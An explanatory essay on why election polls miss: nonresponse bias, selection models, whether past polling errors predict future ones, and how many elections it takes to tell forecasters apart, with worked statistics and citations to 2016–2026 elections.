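The value of 0.005 is realistic for raw data. Meng took it from a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, by comparing the official results in each state with the answers of 35,829 people confirmed to have voted. On average, *ρ* was about −0.005 for Trump's supporters and close to zero for Hillary Clinton's. However, Meng deliberately left the answers unweighted, and published national polls in 2016 missed the margin by only 1 point, compared with 5 in his example.

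How pollsters find people also affects the error. The political scientist Michael Bailey explains in *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2024) that when pollsters choose at random whom to contact, the error depends on the response rate, while in polls of volunteers it grows with the size of the population. Random contact therefore limits the error, though the people who answer may still not be a random sample.

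### What happened when there was a count to check against?

Vaccination surveys are an unusually clean test of this because the US government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures on how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between January and May 2021.

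| Survey | Approximate size | Overestimate by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 responses a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 responses per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 responses per wave | Tracked the official count well |

The smallest survey gave by far the most accurate estimate of vaccine uptake. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the very large Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Weighting the responses by the traits that the surveys had recorded did not remove the selection bias.

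Even without the official count, a clever reader could have reasoned that at least one survey was biased, because the surveys disagreed by far more than chance allows. But the disagreement doesn't show which survey is wrong, and trusting the majority would have been a mistake, since the two biased surveys were much closer to each other than to the accurate one. A reader who knew how each survey recruited people might have preferred the small one, which was designed more carefully to reach a representative group. That would have been good judgment, but it would have relied on knowledge about survey methods that researchers gained by checking earlier surveys against the truth.

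Disagreement is also no help against shared error, which is the usual difficulty with election polls.

### Can a statistical model find the bias?

Statisticians have built many models of why people don't answer polls, and the right one might reveal a bias. Most of these models assume either that data are *missing at random*, meaning that respondents and nonrespondents have the same views on average once they match on everything the pollster has observed, or that nonresponse is *informative*, meaning that their views still differ. The blog series *Survey Statistics* (2025) points out that ordinary weighting assumes data are missing at random within each group.

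Comparing how well models fit the observed data can't, in general, show which of these assumptions is right. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every model with informative missingness, there is another model in which data are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well.

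The proof splits the model into two parts. The first describes who answers and what they say, and it can be tested against data. The second predicts the missing answers from the observed ones. A statistician can keep the first part, replace the second with predictions that assume answers are missing at random, and fit the observed data exactly as well. Tests for informative nonresponse are valid only if the assumed model of nonresponse is right.

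Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of about 2,000 people taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Staying at home would count as a "no" vote, so the government wanted to know what share of voters would both turn out and vote "yes". About a quarter of respondents answered "don't know" to at least one of the two questions. The worst-case bounds on the share ran from 69.4% to 90.4%. Nine statistical models gave estimates between 74.1% and 89.2%, and four of them reproduced the observed answers perfectly. The missing-at-random counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

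Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using missingness at random as the main analysis. The assumption worked well in Slovenia, but the evidence for that is the result of the vote. Before the vote, a model that gave 74.1% was as compatible with the bounds as one that gave 89.2%. The people who said "don't know" had at least agreed to take the survey, unlike the 95% or more who are missing from a typical American poll.

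Manski is not convinced by Occam's razor, the principle that a reasoner should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The principle is popular in artificial intelligence research, and he quotes the theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who say that following it is generally considered rational. But he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he thinks the word "simple" is too vague to settle the matter. In polling, the simplest hypothesis is presumably that nonrespondents resemble respondents with the same traits. That was close to the truth in Slovenia, but it may well have been what went wrong in the American polls of 2020.

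### What does Heckman's selection model add?

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed the best-known method for correcting selection bias. One of the problems it addressed was that researchers who study women's wages can observe them only for women who have jobs. The method uses two equations, one for the outcome and one for whether the researcher gets to see it. For a survey, they look like this:

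outcome: *y* = *a* + *bx* + *u*

the person answers if *c* + *dx* + *ez* + *v* > 0

Here *x* is an observed trait such as age, and *z* is something that affects whether people answer but not what they think. The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything unobserved. If they are correlated, people who are unusually willing to answer also have unusual opinions, and the sample is biased. Heckman assumed that *u* and *v* jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With *v* scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among people who answer is then

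*a* + *bx* + *rs* × *λ*(*c* + *dx* + *ez*)

where *r* is the correlation between *u* and *v*, *s* is the standard deviation of *u*, and *λ* is a known function that gets smaller as people become more likely to answer. The last term is the selection bias. The researcher estimates the chance of answering, calculates *λ*, and sees how strongly the outcomes vary with it. That yields an estimate of the bias, which the researcher can remove.

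The additional information comes from the assumptions, so this does not contradict the two-worlds argument. In the two-worlds poll, the pollster observes two numbers, the response rate and the candidate's support among respondents. A version of the model for yes-or-no answers has three unknowns: the average willingness to respond, the candidate's true support and the correlation *r*. Many combinations of these fit the two numbers perfectly, including some in which she wins and some in which she loses.

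If the pollster has data on traits but no suitable *z*, the correction depends entirely on the curvature of *λ*, and therefore on the assumption of a bell curve. Bailey stresses in *Randomized Response Instruments* (2024) that selection models generally need a variable that belongs in the response equation but not the outcome equation. Such variables are hard to find in ordinary polling data. Age, education and interest in politics all affect both whether people answer and how they vote.

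### How to tell the two worlds apart

A forecaster can bring in outside knowledge through a *prior*, the probability they give to each world before seeing the poll. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by how many times as likely the data are in one world as in the other. The data are equally likely in these two worlds, so the multiplier is 1. A forecaster who thought there was an 80% chance that the candidate was winning still thinks so after a poll of 1,000 people or 10 million.

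A good prior still helps. If 80% of such races are of the winning kind, a forecaster who always says 52% will have an average error of 0.76 points of vote share, compared with 1.9 for one who always says 50.1%. More intelligent forecasters may well have better priors, because they can draw on more of what they know about people and past polls. But if that knowledge comes from old elections, relying on it means assuming that the bias hasn't changed.

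Facts about the people who didn't answer can also help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, used records of why people had not been tested. Some had moved away during the survey, and the researchers assumed this was unrelated to whether they had HIV. That assumption narrowed the worst-case bounds. A similar assumption would help much less in a poll with a 5% response rate. Even if half of the nonrespondents had changed their phone numbers, and this was unrelated to how they vote, the range would only shrink from 2.6%–97.6% to about 5%–95%.

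The most promising method is to create the missing variable *z*. Bailey recommends that pollsters randomly assign people to contact methods that get different response rates. For example, a pollster could offer a randomly chosen half of the sample $20 to take part. Since chance decides who gets the offer, the two halves have the same political views on average. If the money changes who answers but not what they say, any difference in the results must come from the extra people it brought in.

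Suppose the money raises the response rate from 5% to 10% in both worlds. In the world where she is winning, the extra respondents back her at 52%, so the poll shows 52% with or without the money. In the world where she is losing, if the extra respondents are typical of people who don't normally answer, 48% of them back her. The paid half of the poll then shows 50%, while the unpaid half still shows 52%. The two worlds no longer produce the same data, and with about 5,000 respondents in each half, the 2-point difference would be twice its standard error.

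The experiment can therefore detect a bias that reasoning about the original poll could not. Measuring the bias is harder, because 90% of voters still haven't answered. There are now four observed numbers and four unknowns, so a selection model can produce a single estimate. But if a pollster fits the standard bell-curve version to a fall from 52% to 50%, it puts the candidate's true support at about 39%, when the right answer is 48.2%. The model assumes that support keeps falling as people become more reluctant to answer, whereas in this example support is 48% among all those who don't normally answer, however reluctant they are.

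The experiment can also miss a bias completely. In a third possible world, 52% of the usual respondents and 52% of the people who answer for $20 support her, but only 47.8% of the remaining 90% do. Her true support is again 48.2%, yet both halves of the poll show 52%. To rule this out, the pollster has to assume that people who respond to money reveal something about people who don't respond at all. Incentives that raise the response rate much further would make that assumption less important.

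Bailey acknowledges that selection models can fail. His book *Polling at a Crossroads* (2024) recommends first using the randomized design to look for informative nonresponse, then applying ordinary weights if there is no sign of it and a selection model if there is. In a real survey with such a design, he found that Democrats who responded were much more liberal on race than Democrats who did not, a bias that weighting by party would not have fixed. The pattern was especially strong among White Democrats and absent among other Democrats.

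A sufficiently intelligent forecaster could have come up with Bailey's design, chosen the best incentive and calculated how many people to contact without new data. But it could not have worked out from existing answers how the reluctant Democrats felt about race. Even with the experiment, that finding depends on a model of people who never answered, and there is no official count of racial attitudes to check it against.

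## How much do past errors say about the next one?

A forecaster who can't detect the bias in this year's polls can still measure the bias in earlier ones by comparing them with the vote counts. Many Democratic voters did something like this before the 2026 midterms. According to Novicoff, quoted in Political Wire, they saw strong numbers for their party, remembered the misses of 2016 and 2024, and braced for disappointment. They assumed that the old bias would carry over. The value of past errors depends on how much of the bias carries over and how well anyone can know that.

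### An ideal statistician's forecast

In the simplest model of a changing bias, each election keeps a fixed fraction of the previous bias and adds something new:

*b*(*t*) = *φ* × *b*(*t* − 1) + new shock

Here *b*(*t*) is the polls' bias in election *t*, and *φ* (phi) measures how much of that bias persists to the next election. If *φ* is close to 1, the bias barely changes between elections. If it is 0, the bias in one election doesn't depend on the bias in the last, and if it is negative, the bias tends to switch sides. The shock is whatever has changed since the last election, such as another group of people no longer answering polls. Past results contain no information about the shock.

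If a statistician knows *φ* exactly and has observed every past bias without error, the best forecast of the next bias is *φ* times the latest one. Older elections don't improve the forecast, because in this model their biases affect the next one only through the latest.

If the typical size of the bias, *s* (its standard deviation), stays the same over time, the variances have to balance:

*s*² = *φ*²*s*² + variance of the shock

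The variance of the shock is therefore (1 − *φ*²)*s*², and the statistician's forecast has a typical error of *s*√(1 − *φ*²).

For American elections, 3 points is a reasonable value for *s*. A Washington Post analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) found that polls were biased toward one party or the other by an average of 2 points over 14 election cycles, and Morris puts the usual miss at 2.8. If biases follow a bell curve, those averages imply standard deviations of about 2.5 and 3.5 points.

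| *φ* | Error of the best forecast | Error after adding back the whole last miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 points | 4.24 points |
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 3.55 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 2.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.34 |

With a persistence *φ* of 0.3, perfect knowledge of every past bias reduces a 3-point error by only 0.14 points. To halve the error, *φ* would have to be about 0.87. Because the formula squares *φ*, a bias that reliably switched sides would be as useful as one that reliably stayed on the same side.

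The last column shows the result of assuming that the polls will be wrong by the same amount again. Adjusting the polls on this assumption is better than leaving them alone only if *φ* is above 0.5.

### How well can anyone know the persistence?

Forecasters have to estimate *φ* from the same short record. The standard error of the estimate is roughly √((1 − *φ*²)/*n*), where *n* is the number of elections. With 14 elections and a true value of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.25, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.8. That range includes both a bias that tends to reverse at the next election and one that mostly carries over.

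Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 364 elections. At one every two years, that is more than 700 years, during which *φ* would have to stay the same.

An error in *φ* also makes the forecast worse. When the true value is 0.3, using an estimate from 14 elections raises the typical error from 2.86 points to about 2.96, which removes most of the small gain over ignoring past errors. A more intelligent statistician couldn't reduce this loss much using the results alone, because the formula already describes an efficient estimate.

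### How far back should a forecaster look?

In the model above, each election reveals the bias exactly, but in practice a late swing or another one-off event can also make the count differ from the polls. To estimate a lasting bias, a forecaster then has to average the errors from several elections to reduce the noise, and the average becomes more out of date as older elections are included.

Suppose one-off noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the lasting bias takes a random step of typical size *τ* between elections. If the forecaster uses the average of the last *k* misses to predict the next lasting bias, the expected squared error is

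*σ*²/*k* + *τ*²(*k*/3 + 1/2 + 1/(6*k*))

As *k* grows, the noise term shrinks and the drift term eventually grows. Their sum is smallest when *k* is about √3 × *σ*/*τ*.

If the noise is 3 points and the steps are 1 point, the best window is about five elections, or ten years of federal elections. Other windows do worse:

- Using only the last election gives a typical error of 3.2 points.
- Averaging the last five gives 2.0.
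- Averaging the last 14 gives 2.4.

These are errors in estimating the lasting bias. The next election will also have its own 3 points of noise, so even with the best window, a forecast of the actual miss would typically be off by about 3.6 points.

Now suppose the bias drifts just as fast over a year, but outcomes arrive every day, each with 3 points of independent noise. The best window is then about 140 days, and it measures the lasting bias to within about 0.4 points. With daily outcomes, the forecaster can average away the noise before the bias has moved very far.

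If the steps between elections were as large as the noise, the best window would be only two elections, and the error would be 4 points. Forecasters don't know the size of the steps in advance, so they have to guess which of these situations they are in.

### What no method can beat

The *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, does slightly better than equal weights because it gives less weight to older observations. In the five-election example, it reduces the error in the estimate of the lasting bias from 2.0 points to 1.9. Statisticians have proved that no other method has a lower expected squared error if the noise and the steps are independent, follow bell curves and have known sizes. Under those conditions, 1.9 points is the lowest error anyone can expect from the past results alone.

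Le Cam's two-point lemma gives a more general limit. If two possible worlds would produce similar data but require different answers, no method can do well in both. The lemma gives a minimum error that depends on how far apart the answers are and how much the data overlap. The two worlds with the same poll were the extreme case because their data overlapped completely.

To apply the lemma to drift, suppose the bias can change by at most 1 point between elections and the noise is again 3 points. The polls had no lasting bias for as long as records go back, until the most recent election. Then one of two things happened:

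- In the rising world, the bias was +1 point at the last election and will be +2 at the next.
- In the falling world, it was −1 at the last election and will be −2 at the next.

Only the last election can help the forecaster tell these worlds apart, even if we add a thousand more from before the change. That election's noise is larger than the 2-point difference between the worlds, so even the best test would pick the right one only 63% of the time. By the lemma, every method has an average error of at least 1.5 points in at least one of the worlds.

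This argument requires the noise to be independent between elections and to follow a bell curve, but the bias can move in any way within its 1-point limit. When the drift is slow compared with the noise, the same reasoning gives a minimum error proportional to the cube root of the product of *σ*² and the maximum change per election. If that maximum were an eighth as large, the minimum error would only halve. A plain average over a well-chosen window comes within a constant factor of this minimum, so better reasoning about the same record can reduce the error by at most that factor.

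Neither limit applies to a forecaster who knows something besides past results, such as why the bias is changing.

### Would adding back the last miss have worked?

The table below tests two simple rules on recent elections. One corrects the polls by the polling error in the previous federal election, and the other by the error in the last election of the same kind, so it uses 2020 to correct 2024 and 2022 to correct 2026. Positive numbers mean that the polls or the corrected forecast were too favorable to Democrats. The polling errors through 2024 are AAPOR's figures, which cover state polls in presidential years and all contests in midterms. The 2026 figure is Morris's.

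| Election | Miss in the polls | After adding back the previous miss | After adding back the last miss of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.3 | – | +5.2 |
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.2 | – |
| 2020 | +4.0 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| 2024 | +2.6 | +3.2 | −1.4 |
| 2026 | −3.5 | −6.1 | −2.9 |

Adding back the previous miss would have nearly doubled the average error from 2018 to 2026, from 2.2 points to 4.2. It would have helped only in 2020, by 0.1 points. The same-kind rule would have done better than the raw polls, with an average error of 2.2 points against 2.8 over the five elections it covers.

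Comparing each election with the one before gives an estimate of about −0.4 for *φ*, while comparing elections of the same kind gives about +0.6. Each estimate uses five pairs of elections and has a standard error of about 0.5, so neither is clearly different from zero.

A forecaster could have defended either rule in advance. The previous election best reflects how pollsters currently work, but presidential elections bring out people who skip midterms and may be harder to poll. The same-kind rule looks better now mainly because polls underestimated Republicans in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Trump was on the ballot in all three, so we can't tell from them whether polls underestimate Republicans in presidential elections generally or only when he runs.

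Corrections of this size can change the predicted winner. Talarico led by 2.6 points in Stevenson's Texas average and won the Senate race easily. Subtracting 2.9 points, the Post's figure for the 2024 miss, would have put him narrowly behind.

Branstetter, Chian and colleagues tested a more careful correction in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024). They matched more than 1,500 versions of pollsters' names to 481 organizations and calculated each organization's average error in all earlier elections back to 2004. They then used those averages to adjust the polls in a forecasting model and compared the model's accuracy with and without the adjustment.

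The adjustment made little difference to presidential forecasts in 2012 and 2016. In 2020 it reduced the average error in swing states by about 1.8 points, although it increased the error in the late forecasts for Nevada by more than 4 points. It improved Senate forecasts in every election year from 2012 to 2022 except 2014, when it made them almost 2 points worse. It didn't improve forecasts of governors' races overall.

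The adjustment failed in 2014. Polls had leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012, so it moved the 2014 forecasts towards Democrats just as the polls began to lean Democratic. By 2024 the adjustment had changed direction and moved the polls 2.1 points towards Republicans on average, which would have removed most of that year's error. A shift of the same size in 2026 would have increased Morris's 3.5-point miss to more than 5 points. A long average of past errors works only while the bias keeps its direction, so forecasters can't use it to anticipate a reversal.

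In *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,240 polls from eight German national elections between 1994 and 2021. The average bias ranged from 0.9 points for the Greens to 3.2 for the Christian Democrats, and most of it was common to all the polling firms. They conclude that measuring the errors in past polls doesn't by itself help to predict the size or direction of current ones. They don't report a separate test of this, and eight elections would be too few to rule out a moderate tendency for errors to persist from one election to the next.

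Past polling errors are an unreliable guide to the next one partly because pollsters study them too. *Political Predictors of Polling Errors*, the final report of a German research project, says that pollsters' constant changes of method are an inherent difficulty in explaining polling errors, and that some observers suspect the errors are essentially unpredictable. Branstetter and colleagues cite other German research in which the errors oscillated because pollsters overcorrected after each election.

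Pollsters' corrections can make polling errors reverse direction from one election to the next. Suppose that without any correction, the polls would have a bias of 3 points in one election and none in the next. If pollsters subtract 3 points in the second election, they create a 3-point error in the opposite direction. If the uncorrected biases are unrelated from one election to the next and pollsters always subtract the last one in full, the errors in published polls have a correlation of −0.5 between consecutive elections. A forecaster who then also adjusts for the last published error is correcting a second time for a bias that pollsters have already overcorrected.

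Some analysts saw this possibility before the 2026 vote. Sean Trende, quoted in Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026), suggested that pollsters might have overcorrected for their earlier misses or relied too heavily on 2024 turnout patterns, but he could also think of reasons the polls might be underestimating Republicans. Morris warned in September that polls might be too low for Democrats because of how pollsters were making their samples politically representative. He was right about the direction, though he later attributed most of the miss to turnout models. Thinking about causes worked better here than extrapolating from past misses, but before the vote it was hard to know which explanation was right.

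### Can other countries and offices supply the missing data?

America's 14 election cycles are a tiny part of the record. Americans also vote for senators and governors, and the German project has collected more than 74,000 polls from over 2,400 elections in 60 countries. If errors persisted to a similar degree everywhere, a forecaster could use data like these to estimate their persistence far more precisely.

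*Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, by Jennings and Wlezien, is the best-known study of this kind. It covers 30,916 national polls from 351 general elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. In the 220 elections where they could compare the average of the final week's polls with the result, the average error was about 2 points in a party's or candidate's vote share. In the countries where they knew the sample sizes, the average error was 1.8 points, compared with the 0.7 that chance alone would produce.

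These errors have stayed about the same size for decades. They averaged 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 from 2000 onwards, even though response rates collapsed. In 11 countries with regular polling since 1977, errors fell by about 0.8 points over 40 years. Eleven elections from 2015 to 2017, including some well-known polling failures, had an average error of 2.6 points for the main parties, compared with an earlier norm of 2.3 for large parties.

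This record helps forecasters decide how confident to be. If a candidate leads by 3 points in an average of 25 large polls, a forecaster who considers only sampling error will be almost certain that the candidate will win, but one who knows that the polls' shared error in the margin has a standard deviation of about 3 points will give the candidate an 84% chance.

But the study provides almost no evidence about which candidate the next error will favor. Jennings and Wlezien mostly analyze the size of errors, ignoring their direction, because positive and negative errors tend to cancel out across parties and elections. Errors could stay at 2 points for 70 years while their direction changed at random.

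Whether the pooled elections are similar enough therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to know. One test is whether a forecaster shown the errors from two elections, without labels, would have any reason to match either error to either election. If not, it is reasonable to pool them. The sizes of errors roughly meet this test after some adjustments. Jennings and Wlezien found that errors were about 0.5 points larger in presidential elections, 0.9 points larger for parties with over 20% of the vote, and 0.8 points smaller under proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes.

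Predicting the direction of the next error from past ones also requires that the errors share a cause. German pollsters greatly overestimated the Christian Democrats in 2005, but that is no reason to expect American pollsters to overestimate Republicans. It is more reasonable to pool elections in which pollsters use similar methods and have trouble reaching similar people.

American races for different offices meet that condition better, but they are not independent. *Electoral predictors of polling errors*, a study of 9,298 polls in 367 US Senate races from 1990 to 2022, covers only 17 regular election years. If errors in the same year had a correlation of 0.4, those races would be worth about 40 independent ones for estimating the average bias. They provide only 16 comparisons for learning whether a national bias lasts from one election to the next. The study also found that errors have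 become smaller but more uniform, so averaging cancels out less error. *A Moving Target*, a study of 794 polls from 21 British general elections, likewise found that a substantial part of the variation in error is between elections. More polls of the same election can't show how the next one will differ.

Pooling countries could still improve the estimate of *φ*. Suppose a very large international dataset gave the average persistence exactly, and individual countries differed from that average by about 0.15. Using the average for the United States would then give a typical error of 0.15, compared with 0.25 from 14 American elections alone. Combining the two would reduce the error to about 0.13. If countries differed by more than 0.25, the American elections would give a better estimate than the international average, though combining them would still help a little.

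However, *φ* is only a small part of what the forecaster doesn't know. In the example with a 3-point spread and a persistence of 0.3, learning *φ* exactly would reduce the typical forecast error only from 2.96 points to 2.86. The remaining error comes from the new shock, and other countries' elections can reduce it only if they help the forecaster recognize the shock's causes before the vote.

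## How long does it take to prove forecasting skill?

Some forecasters may be better than others at recognizing what has changed since the last election. The obvious way to find them is to compare their past forecasts with the results. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) worked out how many presidential elections that would take.

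### Beating a coin flip

The analysis starts with a forecaster who predicts the winner of each election and a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin. The forecaster has the same chance of being right each time, the pundit's guesses are unrelated to the forecaster's, and each election is independent of the others. These assumptions are generous because they make every election as informative as possible.

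Suppose the forecaster is right 75% of the time, as Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight was over four presidential elections. After one election, the forecaster is ahead only if they were right and the pundit was wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. They are behind 12.5% of the time and tied otherwise. It takes 24 elections for their chance of being ahead to pass 95%.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
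|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

A forecaster with 55% accuracy has a third of the edge over a coin flip that one with 65% accuracy has, and takes almost nine times as long to prove skill. This is because the forecaster's expected lead over the coin grows in proportion to the number of elections, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of that number.

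The 95% standard is a convention. Reaching an 80% chance that the better forecaster is ahead would take about nine elections instead of 24, which is still about 36 years.

### Telling good from better

Most people who follow forecasts want to know which of several competent forecasters to trust. To study this, Grimmer and colleagues imagine the same election repeated many times, with a favorite whose true chance of winning is 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always gives the favorite an 89% chance and is therefore perfectly calibrated, while the rivals always give a lower chance.

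The perfect forecaster needs seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who says 50%. The same chance against a rival who says 70% takes 25 elections, or a century, and against one who says 85% it takes 647 elections, or 2,588 years.

The last number is easy to reconstruct. If two forecasters never change their probabilities, the one closer to the share of elections the favorite has won gets the better Brier score. The midpoint of 85% and 89% is 87%, so the perfect forecaster leads only while that share is above 87%. After *T* elections, the share has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11/*T*). For a 95% chance that it is above 87%, the 2-point gap between 89% and 87% has to equal about 1.645 standard errors, which takes roughly 660 elections.

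Grimmer and colleagues also state that the wait is the same when forecasts are scored by average absolute error, but their own formula contradicts this. Under that score, the higher forecast does better whenever the favorite wins more than half the time, so three elections would be enough. Those elections wouldn't demonstrate skill, though, because a forecaster who always said 100% would beat the perfect one.

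The very long waits are for small differences in skill. Someone who mistakenly trusts the 85% forecaster has a Brier score that is worse by only 0.0016 on average. But the gap between 70% and 89% is large, and it would still take a century to detect.

### Why 50 states count as about two

A presidential election produces a result in every state, which might seem to provide 50 tests at once. Grimmer and colleagues explain why it doesn't with a formula for how much luck affects a forecaster's measured accuracy:

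variance of measured accuracy = *σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) + *σ*²*ρ*/*T*

Here *N* is the number of states, *T* is the number of elections, and *σ*² is the variance of a single call, which is either right or wrong. The correlation *ρ* measures how much the calls in two states tend to be right or wrong together in the same election.

The term *σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) is the luck specific to each state, such as a local scandal in the last week. Adding either states or elections shrinks it. The term *σ*²*ρ*/*T* is the luck that all states share, such as a nationwide polling error. It doesn't contain *N*, so only more elections can reduce it.

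With one election, 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.01*σ*² + 0.5*σ*² = 0.51*σ*². A single independent outcome would have a variance of *σ*², so the election is equivalent to 1/0.51, or about 1.96, independent outcomes. With 100 states this would rise to 1.98, and counting every county separately wouldn't raise it above 2. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 50 states would be equivalent to 8.5 independent outcomes.

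If every state were as hard to call as the national result, two outcomes per election would cut the wait from 24 elections to 12, or 48 years. In practice, most states are easy to call, and everyone gets them right. A forecaster can also be more accurate on average across the states but less accurate about who becomes president, because a few large swing states matter far more than the rest.

Counting one outcome on many days has the same problem. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that his model beat the prediction market Kalshi on all 95 days from August to the election. The model gave Democrats a higher chance than the market did every day, and Democrats won, so this is closer to one success than to 95.

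For a more realistic test, Grimmer and colleagues simulated whole election maps from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, preserving its correlations between states. They ran 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections each. Because they treated the model as the truth, its forecast was perfect by construction, and they counted how many elections it took to distinguish it from four other forecasts.

| Rival forecast | State Brier scores | Winners of states | Electoral votes, squared error |
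|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 17 elections | 55 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 27 | 29 |

In the simulation, the time needed to tell forecasts apart depends heavily on the choice of score. Distinguishing The Economist's forecast from the perfect one takes 84 years with state Brier scores and 1,208 years with squared error in electoral votes. Even the outdated 2016 forecast takes 56 years to distinguish from the perfect one. The simulation can't show which of these forecasts was best.

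All of these figures assume that elections don't change, but one method may be better in one period and another in the next. Forecasts based on polls missed the popular vote by about 0.5 points of vote share in 2008 and 2012, compared with 1.7 for forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. Someone who chose polls after 2012 because of that record would have chosen the less accurate method for the next two elections. In 2016 and 2020, the polls-based forecasts missed by 1.2 points and the fundamentals-based forecasts by 0.3. Over all four elections, the two methods were about equally accurate.

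### Do vote margins settle it faster?

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on The Economist's election model, agrees with much of this but thinks Grimmer and colleagues overstate it. His main objection, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), is that they compare forecasts with a coin flip only on who won, when forecasters also predict the margin. In 1984, for example, a good model would have shown Ronald Reagan winning about 60% of the two-party vote, so a coin flip would have been a ridiculous forecast.

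Grimmer and colleagues replied with the example of Steven Rosenstone, a political scientist who built an early forecasting model. If he was right 85% of the time and started in 1980, his record could not be distinguished from the coin-flipper's until 2028. Gelman answered that this again ignores the vote margins. But he conceded that if all future elections are as close as those of 2016 and 2020, national forecasts won't be much better than coin flips at picking the winner.

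Comparing forecasters on their predicted margins, not just their predicted winners, can greatly reduce the number of elections needed to show who is better. Suppose two forecasters predict the margin with typical errors of 3 and 4 points, their errors are independent, and the actual margins have a standard deviation of 5 points. The better forecaster needs more than 400 elections for a 95% chance of having called more winners, but about 35 for the same chance of having a lower average squared error in the margin. With one election every four years, 35 elections still take 140 years. If the typical errors are 3 and 3.5 points, the squared-error comparison takes about 115 elections.

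The 2024 election shows how little we can learn about a forecaster's skill from who won. Silver's final forecast gave each candidate a 50% chance, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. But the forecast also modeled how the states would move together. Gelman's *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) recounts that Silver and Morris both warned before the vote that a normal polling error could give all seven swing states to one candidate. Trump won all seven. A forecaster who treated the states as seven separate coin flips would have given that result a 1 in 128 chance, so the state results were strong evidence against that forecaster, even though Trump's overall win was not.

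Gelman and his critics agree on the harder problem, which is choosing between reasonable forecasts. Gelman thinks this is practically impossible to do on accuracy alone. Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight at the time, was confident that he could beat random guesses, because they don't take into account known patterns such as Wyoming's reliable Republican vote. He suggested comparing forecasters with a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time. That is a fairer test, but it takes longer to show that a forecaster is more accurate than the pundit.

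### Can forecasters use other elections?

Forecasting other elections as well is the fastest way to collect outcomes. If midterms count and each two-year cycle provides two independent outcomes, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 years instead of 96 to pull ahead of the coin-flipper. The same forecaster could do it in six months by covering 50 independent national elections a year. At that rate, the 647 elections needed to separate a forecaster who is right 89% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time would take 13 years.

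Judging forecasters by their record in other elections assumes that their skill carries over to presidential ones. Grimmer and colleagues doubt this, because presidential elections pose their own difficulties and a model that works elsewhere may fail there. The polling record gives their doubt some support, since polls underestimated Republicans in the last three presidential elections but showed little bias in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. A forecaster with a good record in 40 countries has shown general skill with polls, but may not understand which Americans have stopped responding to them.

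### Judging a model by its parts

People can also assess a forecast before the outcome is known by examining how it was made. Crane and Martin (2017) argue in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* that this is necessary, because an assessment is useful only if it comes before the result. They would check whether the data are relevant, whether the model accounts for the main sources of error, and whether the prediction follows from the model.

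A single election can be strong evidence against a very confident forecast. In 2016 the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. If the polls' shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points, that much confidence requires a lead of about 7 points. She led the national polls by about 3, so the overconfidence was visible before the election. The result was also unusually informative, because Trump's victory was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which gave Clinton a 72% chance, as under Princeton's.

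Forecasts can also be tested by how they move during a campaign. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) points out that a sound forecast should be a *martingale*, which means that today's probability equals the average of what it might be tomorrow. Big swings should therefore be rare. A sound forecast that stands at 90% has at most a one in nine chance of later falling to 10%, because it can't rise above 100% and a higher chance of falling would pull its average below 90%. The chance of this happening in three campaigns in a row is at most 1 in 729, so if a model's forecasts did this, the obvious conclusion would be that the model is faulty.

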